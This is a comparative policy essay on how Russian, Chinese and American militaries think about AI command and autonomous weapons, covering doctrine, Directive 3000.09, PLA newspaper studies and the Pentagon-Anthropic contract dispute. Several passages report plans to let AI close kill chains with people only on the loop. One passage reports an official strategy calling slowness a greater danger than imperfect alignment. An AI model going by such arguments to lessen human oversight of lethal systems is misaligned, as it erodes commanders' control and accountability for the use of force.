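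Russia's belief in technological sovereignty explains its push for domestic military technology better than sanctions do, though its officials stress sanctions. Organisers of the ministry's 2022 arms forum presented domestic software and hardware as the only route to widespread AI under sanctions, as Aviation & Defence Universe's *Congress Strategic Leadership and Artificial Intelligence Technologies starts at Army 2022* (2022) reports. In practice, Bondar finds, developers adapt foreign models that anyone can download, including the American LLaMA, the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen, and run them on closed military networks. Glaz runs on the controllers of Chinese commercial drones. The wish for independence is also older than the sanctions. Work on Astra Linux began in 2008, and the ministry adopted it in 2013, a year before the annexation of Crimea brought the first major Western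 restrictions.

The ministry also follows tradition when it standardises tools that work, teaches them in academies and tries to integrate them into a larger system. In August 2025 Belousov announced Svod, a new system for tactical awareness that may partly rework the failed one, and in September a ministry council met to plan unified management of all drones. The war interrupted the push for central command but did not end it. However, tradition may not explain the drone plan, because Russian drones regularly jam one another and any large army would want to stop that.

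The pilot database is similarly ambiguous. One would expect an autocracy to automate the supervision of subordinates in this way, but Bondar recommends that the United States build its own pipeline for battlefield data, which suggests that an army can want one without an autocratic motive.

Russian doctrine is most consistent about the commander's authority, but practice has so far tested this belief least. Russian officers give up little by reserving decisions for people while the military has no certified software that can read an operational order. This may soon change, because by mid-2025 Russian companies had moved from experimenting with language models to fully deploying them, and Bondar expects civilian engineers to adapt such models for headquarters. The objection to machine command should weaken as those systems improve if it is mainly technical, as it is in much of Burenok's argument.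 But if it comes from a deeper belief about what a commander is, Russian headquarters will still require a person to decide, even when waiting for the decision slows them down in battle.

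## What does Chinese military thought say about AI and human commanders?

Chinese officers learn that war passes through a series of "forms", each arising from the technology of its time. The usual list is cold weapons such as swords, hot weapons such as guns, mechanisation, and informatisation, the present form. In informatised warfare, sensors, data networks and precision weapons work as one system. An army wins by paralysing the enemy's system, for instance by knocking out its command posts and radars, and need not annihilate its troops. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, expects the next form to be intelligentised warfare, with AI at its centre.

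### A form of war with official approval

The idea of forms of war has the same Marxist root as the Soviet idea of military-technical revolutions. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a standard PLA textbook, follows Friedrich Engels in treating warfare as a reflection of material reality. In China, the Communist Party and the PLA leadership decide what the character of modern war is, which Russian theorists still debate. Puranen and Kukkola explain that the leadership names the current form of war and a "primary strategic direction", at present towards Taiwan and the South China Sea. The guidelines that govern Chinese military strategy are based on these two judgements. The form of war also determines the main style of operations, which lower-level commanders must adapt to.

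The theory that technology moves war from one form to the next makes intelligentised warfare look inevitable. It implies that an army can choose when to adopt the new form, but not whether to. An officer can more easily question whether a particular AI system works than whether AI will transform war, because questioning the transformation means disagreeing with both the theory and the leadership. Xi Jinping, who heads the Party and its Central Military Commission, told the PLA in 2017 to speed up intelligentisation.

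The existence of four past forms of warfare does not prove that a fifth is coming, or that it will be about AI. Official texts place the world in the earliest phase of intelligentisation and give no date for its full arrival, so no delay could count as evidence against the prediction. Chinese authors also draw much of their evidence from American practice. The textbook, for example, cites the growing share of American strikes carried out by drones, which it puts at one third. Chinese theory is therefore partly a forecast of what the United States will do, although it is presented as a law of history.

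China has published no strategy for military AI. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, noted that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentised warfare and that its definitions of the term were deliberately vague. Nearly everything specific comes from individual officers and scholars, who disagree with one another. A 2020 article in War on the Rocks, an American defence journal, warned foreign analysts that the Chinese military "is not a hive mind" and that they must separate central guidance from debate.

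### Six assumptions about AI

Puranen and Kukkola examined the Chinese debate over the same decade as the Russian one, using Chinese books, academic articles and military newspapers. They found six core assumptions. The first is that unmanned and increasingly autonomous weapons will take over the fighting. The reasons are largely economic. A machine without a crew needs no cockpit or life support, and its operators need less training than pilots. A fully autonomous machine needs no operator, and engineers can copy its software into the next one. Machines also feel no fear, fatigue or anger. Chinese authors expect people to fight beside such machines at first and later to command them from the rear.

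The second assumption concerns what Chinese writers call the operation system, the network that joins sensors, headquarters and weapons. Its sensors already produce more data than people can process. AI would first sort this data and then help the commander decide what to do, forming a "hybrid intelligence" of human and machine. In the version Puranen and Kukkola describe, the commander sets a broad objective, the system generates several plans, and the commander picks one and develops it. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, found a stronger version in the Chinese debate, in which AI itself takes command and makes decisions alongside human officers, each making up for the other's weaknesses. Writers use similar language for both versions, even though AI only assists with planning in the first.

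Chinese authors also expect large, expensive platforms such as destroyers and fighters to give way gradually to shifting combinations of people and small unmanned systems. The fourth assumption is that the decisive contest will move into the "cognitive domain". Mechanised armies sought superior firepower and manoeuvre, and informatised armies seek superior information. In intelligentised war, the winner will be the side that turns information into action faster while confusing the other side's commanders. The fifth, closely related assumption is that this struggle goes on below the threshold of open war, through economic, cyber and psychological pressure.

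The last assumption is that AI changes the nature of military power and so lets a lagging country leap into the lead. Many Chinese scholars believe that China could challenge American dominance even if it intelligentised only a small share of its forces. This idea has more official backing than most, since Puranen and Kukkola trace it to the 2020 edition of the textbook.

Other ideas in the debate are only the views of individual writers. In a 2021 book, Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng divide intelligentisation into three phases. In the first, which peaks by 2030, AI handles routine tasks such as intelligence analysis. In the second, around the 2050s, autonomous drones and small swarms increasingly fight without their human commanders in the loop. In the third, which is distant and undated, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) takes charge of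 whole formations and decides by itself how to design and conduct operations. No official text adopts this timetable, and the third phase contradicts articles about commanders in the PLA's own newspaper. The book also predates the rapid advances of the following years, so its dates are a poor guide to when the technology will be ready. Pang Hongliang of the National Defence University suggests, equally speculatively, that robotic forces will make limited wars between great powers easier to manage.

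### How far the Chinese and Russian debates differ

Puranen and Kukkola find that Chinese authors expect AI to change war more fundamentally than Russian authors do, whose views are more traditional. Chinese authors predict new kinds of military unit, which Russian authors hardly discuss. They also expect AI to start a revolution in cognitive warfare, while Russian authors fit AI into their existing theories of information war. In this comparison, Russian authors still see AI as one important tool among several in informatised war, a form of war that Chinese authors assume is ending.

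Part of the contrast may come from the sources. The Chinese material includes book-length studies, and Hu and Sun's book supplies much of the most futuristic content. The Russian material comes mainly from periodicals, and a journal article gives an author less room to speculate about the 2050s. Russia has also been fighting a large war since 2022, which gives its officers good reason to focus on equipment they need soon. The difference over merging human and machine judgement remains, but these points make it a less certain sign of distinct cultures.

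Chinese and Russian writers both measure progress in command against American networks, especially a Pentagon project to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. The PLA is arguably building an equivalent. The Chinese vision of small, recombining units also resembles the American concept of Mosaic Warfare. Such borrowing has a long history. Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, traces Chinese work on "command automation" to a pilot project that Premier Zhou Enlai ordered in 1973. She finds that the PLA studied American and Russian concepts closely but wanted an approach suited to Chinese conditions. Puranen and Kukkola do not think China and Russia share a single view of future war. Military cooperation could bring their views closer, probably on Chinese terms, but Russian traditionalism and pride are obstacles.

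### The commander in the army's newspaper

The *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, is the best evidence of what the PLA will publicly commit itself to. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of its articles, published between January 2018 and June 2026, for set phrases about AI, command and Party control. The number of articles that explicitly left the final decision, or the responsibility for it, with a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The number linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same years, so most of the increase reflects growing coverage of the subject. Even as enthusiasm for AI grew, the share of these articles that left the decision or responsibility with a human rose slightly.

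The usual argument is that only a person can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. Writers in the newspaper defend the human commander on operational grounds well over 20 times as often as on political ones, by Lim's count. Lim points out that operational and political grounds are hard to separate in a Party army, and that officers' private beliefs cannot be inferred from an official newspaper. The counts show which position the institution keeps authorising.

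That position matches the prediction drawn from Mao Zedong's teaching that people, not weapons, decide wars. It has also outlasted a purge of the high command and several years of rapid progress in AI, as a deep-rooted belief should. However, the argument from responsibility is not distinctively Chinese, since Russia has told the United Nations much the same. A government may also have practical reasons to want a named person to blame when a weapon goes wrong.

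The extent of the commander's authority is less clear. According to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025), a *PLA Daily* article published at the end of 2024 favored a model in which humans plan and AI executes. The article described AI as limited by its algorithms and short on originality, while a human commander can respond to events and exploit an enemy's weaknesses. This model ranks people above machines but does not require a person to approve each attack, so it would allow a drone to choose its own targets within a commander's plan.

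Two officers from an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, took the idea further in the same newspaper in January 2025. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) quote their proposal in a RAND study of more than 100 recent Chinese publications on military AI. The officers compare precision strikes to a dispatch service handing out orders. Headquarters issues a live list of targets without deciding in advance which weapon will hit each one. A decision-support system estimates what each available weapon could do to each target, then assigns the strikes, coordinates the firing and "autonomously" closes the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it. A commander who approves the list formally keeps final authority, but the system makes most of the decisions that follow.

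Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) argue in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* that such designs matter more than declarations, because how militaries build and use weapons gradually determines what control they consider acceptable. Operators of existing systems with automated targeting often choose from a list the system provides or have only a short time to veto an attack. If Chinese brigades adopted the dispatch model, their officers would get used to this level of control while their newspaper continued to praise human commanders.

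Chinese institutions also have different goals. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, find "many shades of grey" in China's understanding of how people and machines should share control. They attribute this to competing practices in the economy, science, defence and diplomacy, which pull policy in different directions. Chinese diplomats, for example, support a ban on autonomous weapons but define such weapons narrowly. Organisational interests could explain these differences at least as well as a single national culture could.

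### The Party and the machine

Under Mao's other principle, that the Party must command the gun, human control means control by the Party. The PLA belongs to the Party, and political commissars share command of its units with military officers. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) identify three principles in Chinese official, military and academic writing. The first is the primacy of human control under Party leadership, the second is that each sovereign state sets its own ethical framework, and the third is that ambiguity helps balance international cooperation with national security. Under the first principle, an autonomous decision is a problem even when it is militarily sound, because nobody appointed by the Party made it.

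An experiment by Chinese military engineers illustrates this restraint. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, a team under the senior engineer Jia Chenxing built an AI commander and gave it supreme authority in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA. The AI learns from repeated simulated wars. It has that authority only in the laboratory, so the engineers can study machine command without anyone in the Party giving up power, and the Central Military Commission remains the only body that may command the armed forces.

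The Party also has a strong motive to automate, since it has long doubted the competence of its officers. The PLA's own list of "five incapables" describes officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy their forces or handle the unexpected. A system that assesses the battlefield and drafts plans could help with most of these tasks. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so few of its officers can have combat experience. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) describes AI wargames and predictive models as China's substitute for it.

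Distrust of officers' loyalty and honesty could have the same effect. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that continued corruption in the senior ranks could prompt the leadership to seek AI-enabled command. After studying thousands of PLA procurement requests, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul argued in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026 that Chinese leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may look to AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

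The purge of the high command has made that possibility more serious. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim calls them the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience. By August only two of the commission's seven members remained, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim sees both the purges and the investment in AI as Xi's attempts to control an army whose competence he doubts.

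The evidence for this link is circumstantial. Xi called for faster intelligentisation in 2017, years before these removals, and the United States and Russia also want to use AI in command, though neither has purged its general staff in the same way. Lim also finds almost no support in the *PLA Daily* for replacing commanders with machines. AI may make the vacancies easier for Xi to tolerate, but no available source shows that he removed the officers with that in mind.

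The two effects of Party rule fit the prediction from regime type if we distinguish machines that advise commanders from machines that have authority to act. The Party benefits from a machine that helps a mediocre officer plan, but is worse off if a machine can start or widen a battle without permission. The same prediction applies to Russia, so this pattern alone would not demonstrate a Chinese strategic culture.

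AI that only advises commanders still carries a political risk. The 2020 textbook warns that enemies will step up psychological warfare and attempts to incite defections under informatised and intelligentised conditions, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook*. Maintaining Party control of information inside the PLA is therefore a wartime priority. An AI system that briefs officers is a new source of information, and an enemy might tamper with it. Yet Wang and colleagues found no PLA research devoted to "politically reliable" AI, although civilian departments have issued rules on AI-generated content, including penalties for output that defames the PLA. They suggest that the PLA may assume that any military system will be loyal. The research could also exist in journals that outsiders cannot read.

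### Officers' doubts about data, testing and trust

Many Chinese specialists think AI is not ready for the role that Chinese military theory gives it. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Twenty of these had authors from the PLA or its academies, and most of the rest came from the defence industry and civilian universities. Most authors believed that the United States was ahead in military AI, while a common fear in Washington is that China is ahead.

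Their most specific complaints are about data. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that the military still recorded some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it, so other units could not train their systems on it. China has no recent combat data, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of a real war. A model trained on exercise data may fail when conditions change. Even a war would not fully solve the problem, because confusion and enemy deception make it hard to label battlefield data correctly. Proposed workarounds include algorithms that learn from small samples and partnerships with commercial firms that process data.

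Testing is another weakness. Engineers cannot try an autonomous weapon in every possible situation, and Chinese writers complain that their country lacks agreed standards for the tests it can run. A drone that works well alone also needs testing in a swarm, where its behaviour depends on the communications network and the other drones. Without such tests, officers have little basis for trusting a system's recommendations, especially if they cannot follow its reasoning. Some writers fear that soldiers will refuse to use such systems, while others fear that soldiers will rely on them too much.

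Some of this criticism is out of date, since the best AI systems can now reason by themselves and grasp abstract concepts. The problems of data and trust have lasted longer. In publications from January 2024 to July 2025, Wang and colleagues still found researchers short of data on underwater operations and complex air combat. Other authors worried about hallucinations, in which an AI invents information, and about "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only what the algorithm selects. Scholars also warned that people may miss a machine's mistakes because they are unlike human ones. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argued that since a model cannot take responsibility, its users must understand its limits and decide in advance who is accountable.

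Most of the specialists Bresnick cites feared that AI could damage strategic stability, but Wang and colleagues found little PLA writing on escalation or on AI that escapes human control. Differences between the samples probably explain much of this gap. Bresnick's search terms included "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", which would pick out writers already concerned with those subjects. Wang and colleagues relied heavily on engineering journals.

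Most of these doubts would be familiar to American officers, as Bresnick notes, so they are weak evidence about Chinese culture. Lim identifies one that stems more from Chinese politics. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has a reason to exaggerate his unit's readiness, and any AI trained on readiness reports will learn the exaggeration. The risk is greatest for the planning tools meant to compensate for weak commanders, and much smaller for a system that tracks submarines, which learns mainly from sensors.

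The leadership knows about the false reporting. Regulations issued at the end of 2025 warn against fabricated training results, and the *PLA Daily* mentioned data fabrication 24 times in the first half of 2026, compared with six times in all of 2025. About 340 articles since 2018 have connected AI with the quality or management of data, but Lim found none that linked pressure on officers to misreport with the data that military AI needs. Editors may well forbid the subject because it leads to Xi's own campaign, which would make the problem harder for officers to fix.

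### What the PLA has in use

The PLA has gone furthest with AI in logistics and training. Wang and colleagues found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage supplies and warehouses, and many accounts of its use in education and simulated training. The PLA publications they reviewed discussed faster combat decisions and cooperation between autonomous machines only as concepts, with no evidence of practical use. Secrecy may explain part of this difference, since publicising logistics systems is less risky for an army than publicising targeting systems.

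Other sources report more activity in combat applications. The Decoder, summarising the *Foreign Affairs* article, reports that the PLA is testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and finding targets. At the military parade in September 2025, China displayed ground, underwater and aerial drones, as well as autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly with piloted jets. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes Chinese decision-support systems as emerging and reports that the PLA is interested in AI that processes huge volumes of public data for strategic decisions. Neither procurement requests nor parade displays establish that a system works in battle.

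In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defence Technology had tested swarm software on real drones, and that one operator could control more than 200 of them. The drones fly in precise formation and divide up tasks such as reconnaissance of several targets at once. One person cannot direct 200 aircraft individually, so the software must make many of the smaller decisions. If the PLA armed such a swarm and let it attack at the same pace, the operator would at best be on the loop. The test did not include armed attacks, but it achieved part of Hu and Sun's second phase more than two decades ahead of their timeline.

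No available source describes a Chinese AI that commands troops outside a simulation. BusinessWorld reports that Chinese defence leaders have publicly promised to keep human control over weapons, and the known systems are consistent with that promise. They would also be consistent with it if the technology were not yet good enough to make breaking the promise worthwhile. The dispatch model and the swarm tests suggest that pressure to break it will first become serious at the lower levels of command, where speed matters most and a single strike seems least political.

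## What do American doctrine and practice say about autonomy?

Most American doctrine on autonomy consists of procedures that specify who must approve a weapon, how engineers must test it and who is responsible for its use. American officers learn no official theory of history, as Russian and Chinese officers do. The procedures have outlasted several presidents, but since January 2026 the Pentagon's leaders have treated many of them as obstacles.

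### Machines, delegation and lawyers

The older accounts by Mahnken and Gray say the United States uses firepower and machinery to save its soldiers' lives. That is a motive for adopting autonomous weapons, but it does not determine how the armed forces would control them. Two other American habits are relevant to control.

Under the American doctrine of mission command, a senior officer sets the purpose and limits of an operation and leaves junior commanders to decide how to carry it out. A captain who loses radio contact should keep acting on the senior officer's intent. A drone that loses its radio link is in a similar position, so an American officer may find it easier than a Russian one to let the drone carry on. But unlike a drone, a captain understands why the senior officer wants a bridge destroyed and can be court-martialed for destroying the wrong one. American officers also delegate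 less in practice than the doctrine calls for, since live drone video lets generals direct small actions from another continent.

The other habit is to express restraint through law and procedure. Rules of engagement set out when troops may fire, and military lawyers advise commanders on targets. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) dates the policy of checking weapons against the law of war to 1974. Based on this habit alone, one would expect Washington to handle autonomous weapons through an approval process and to resist a ban. Because delegation makes it easier to release a machine and legal review slows the release, a forecast based on American tradition depends on which habit is stronger.

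### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012 as deputy secretary of defense, and the department last updated it in January 2023. The updated text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), classifies a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets by itself, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model.

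The American category therefore includes weapons with a person on the loop. Russia's 2024 definition excludes both those weapons and ordnance. The difference matters for weapons like the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can reportedly find, choose and hit a target without any contact with an operator. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, cites the V2U as an autonomous weapon in the American sense, but Russia could call it ordnance and so exclude it from its own definition.

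Designers must build both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in a 2016 statement at the United Nations that this vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting. The directive's other requirements are more specific. If a weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Its controls must make clear which actions belong to the operator and which to the machine, and operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Engineers must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and the services must certify that its operators have had suitable training.

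A commander might, for example, release a drone for half an hour over a stretch of desert that holds only enemy armour, to attack any tank it finds. People choose the place, the time and the type of target, but nobody approves the individual shot. This could meet the standard if tests show that the drone keeps to its limits, though the same instructions would probably not meet it over a city. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe how American units behave, but the directive does not contain the phrase "in the loop" or require the practice.

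Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The officials check the design, the test plans or results, the training and the legal review. A weapon needs both approvals again if engineers substantially change its algorithms or commanders want to use it against very different targets.

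| Type of weapon | Example | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous: an operator selects the target or specific target group | A homing missile that an officer fires at a chosen ship | No |
| Autonomous, under supervision, defending a crewed vehicle or staffed base against sudden or massed attack by objects such as missiles | A ship's gun that shoots down missiles | No |
| Autonomous, under supervision, defending an uncrewed vehicle or vessel against objects | A gun that protects a robot boat from drones | No |
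| Autonomous, using non-lethal and non-physical force against equipment | A jammer that disrupts a radar | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | A drone that searches an area and attacks any tank | Yes, twice |

The exemptions for defensive systems are based on long experience with them, though that experience includes Patriot missile batteries shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003.

### Why the directive is not a ban

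The directive does not ban any type of weapon. Even a drone that finds and attacks people on its own could go into service if the reviewers approve it and its use is lawful. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). But Lawfare describes a widespread belief, inside and outside the department, that it bans certain weapons. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or any system that is not a weapon.

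Outsiders cannot judge how strict the reviewers are. Lawfare reports that, as of 2019, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials were still unwilling to discuss the reviews. Developers can avoid the review by leaving the choice of target to an operator. The American company Anduril makes Altius drones that can recognise and track targets and hunt in teams, and it advertises them as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive explained in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack, so the drones work as semi-autonomous weapons. Just Security gives technical limits as one reason that armies restrain such machines. Habit and the wish to avoid a review are other possible reasons, and the public evidence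 does not show how much each one matters.

The boundary between the categories is also uncertain. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the officer selected or choosing targets themselves. The answer would determine whether the weapon needed senior approval.

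In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June 2026 to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. Nearly three weeks after the deadline passed in early September, Wood and Hamilton still described the senior review as part of current procedure. No new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

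### From the Political Declaration to "speed wins"

In February 2023, three weeks after reissuing the directive, the Biden administration launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. According to the text in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, states that endorse it accept that military AI needs a responsible human chain of command and that they should minimise accidents and unintended bias, and they undertake to build systems that their own defence personnel can audit. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that 54 states had endorsed the declaration's ten measures by March 2024 and were planning three working groups. Much of the declaration repeated what the directive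 already required domestically, so it placed few new demands on the United States.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took a very different tone in the AI strategy he issued on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He wanted the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, to become an "AI-first" force. He called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and told the department that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI behaviour that doesn't fully match what people intend. One of the strategy's seven leading projects develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Hegseth also wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. In a speech that month, he listed testing and evaluation among the barriers the department was "blowing up", according to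 Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The strategy changed the department's tone more than its rules. It does not mention Directive 3000.09 but could weaken it indirectly. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that do not come from statute, and the directive's senior review is only department policy. The directive also depends on the department's separate guidance on responsible AI, and Hegseth ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. The clearest new rule was that, within 180 days, every contract for AI services had to permit "any lawful use".

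Trump's June memorandum was more conventional in places. It promises rigorous oversight and AI that people can monitor and correct, and it complains that America's competitors show little regard for human oversight. But it also replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States declined to sign the 2026 document of the summit series where it had launched its own declaration. In September, US diplomats in Geneva were resisting proposed rules on autonomous weapons, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026).

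### The dispute with Anthropic

The "any lawful use" clause led to a conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted no restrictions beyond the law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against both uses, and the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against it in February and March 2026. The main one was to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers the government considers a danger to its security.

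Because the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, Anthropic was asking for a stricter limit than the Pentagon sets for itself. The government could reasonably object to a private company deciding what American forces may do in a war. It also worried that a supplier might alter or withdraw a model that troops depend on. Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable such a system, or change it substantially without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* links this clause directly to the dispute and notes that it would apply even if a company had safety concerns. Russian developers do not have this problem because no supplier can switch off the downloaded models they use.

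Courts have ruled both for and against Anthropic. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation that the Pentagon had made under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

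Regime type explains the form of this dispute better than culture does. An American company could publicly refuse the military and then sue it, and judges ruled against the government once. The case also fits the American habit of arguing about force in legal terms, since the Pentagon asked for freedom to do anything lawful, which still treats the law as a limit. But the law of war contains no general ban on autonomous weapons, so this limit leaves commanders and officials to decide most of what Anthropic wanted to settle in advance.

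### AI in American targeting

Press reports supply most of the public evidence about how American forces used AI in 2026. Grantland and colleagues describe Claude's use in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, although nobody has confirmed the details. According to NOTUS, Claude helped to "orchestrate" 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams work at once and planners may have chosen some targets weeks earlier. The word "orchestrate" also leaves unclear whether Claude found targets, ranked them or only helped with paperwork.

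Early in the same war, American forces struck a girls' school by mistake. Someone had labelled it a military facility, reportedly using outdated data. No available source establishes that AI caused the mistake. A human analyst could also rely on an old label, but a faster process leaves less time to notice that it is old.

If an officer approves each strike, the Pentagon can truthfully say that a system whose software helps draw up the target list has a person in the loop. Directive 3000.09, the country's best-known rule on autonomy, does not cover that software because it is not itself a weapon. CSIS would close this gap by treating the whole chain from finding a target to hitting it as a weapon system. As of July, Just Security had found no report that the United States had deployed an offensive weapon that selects its own targets. AI therefore probably had its greatest influence on American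 attacks in 2026 through tools that the directive does not cover.

The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to give AI a larger role in choosing targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which summarises internal documents that Bloomberg obtained. Under the current rules people initiate actions, but *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (Sputnik, 2026) reports that the new doctrine envisages a later move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and has reasons to make American plans look alarming.

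Some members of Congress want to turn the Pentagon's policy into law. In the summer, the Senate's draft of the annual defense bill would have barred the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS found that neither the draft nor the directive explains the phrase. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a separate bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would write the review of autonomous weapons into law. Its stated purposes include a policy on "maximizing autonomy", so even the senators who want firmer controls expect the military to use more of it.

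### Can a slow culture explain so fast a change?

In less than three years, the United States went from promoting rules for military AI to calling many of its own rules obstacles. This counts against strategic culture as an explanation, because beliefs that take decades to change cannot account for a reversal after an election. The priorities of the president and defense secretary explain the change much better.

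Yet, as Grantland and colleagues observe, both administrations wanted the United States to lead in military AI and saw China as the main competitor. Neither accepted a binding limit on autonomous weapons, since the Biden administration's declaration was voluntary and its directive banned nothing. Explanations based on relative power predict that a country that believes it is ahead will not accept such limits.

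A defender of strategic culture could reply that commanders' habits and legal review continue whatever officials say in speeches. The law-of-war review has lasted more than 50 years under presidents of both parties, and the senior review has already remained in place through one Trump administration. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update to Directive 3000.09 because he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Operators of the Altius drone reportedly kept the final decision even though it could operate without them.

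This reply is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The Altius example comes from a 2023 interview with the head of the company that sells the drone. Any army wants weapons that do not hit its own troops, so a preference for reliability need not be American or cultural. The reviews are also hard to carry out. Wood and Hamilton explain that retraining a model on new battlefield data can change its behaviour in ways that are difficult to trace, and that testing one version can take longer than building the next. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review takes place during development. If reviewers cannot keep up, officials may waive the review more often without abolishing it.

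Hegseth's programme also has traditional features. On 30 September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to take charge of the military's scattered drone efforts. He named the project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which, as he told it, an outnumbered English army used a new technology, the longbow, to defeat the French. France eventually won that war, as Vincent (2026) notes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Johnston recommends favourite analogies as one kind of evidence, and this one expresses the old American hope that better technology can make up for smaller numbers.

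The command's purpose fits the tradition less well. Its planners want large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons, and they want to win "the cost exchange" by making the enemy spend more than they do. Older accounts would lead one to expect mass at low cost from Russia. Hegseth also wants the command to have powers like those of a military service, partly because the existing structure has slowed the adoption of cheap drones. This suggests that organisational interests have held autonomy back. The command should start work by October 2027. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but under the memo Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

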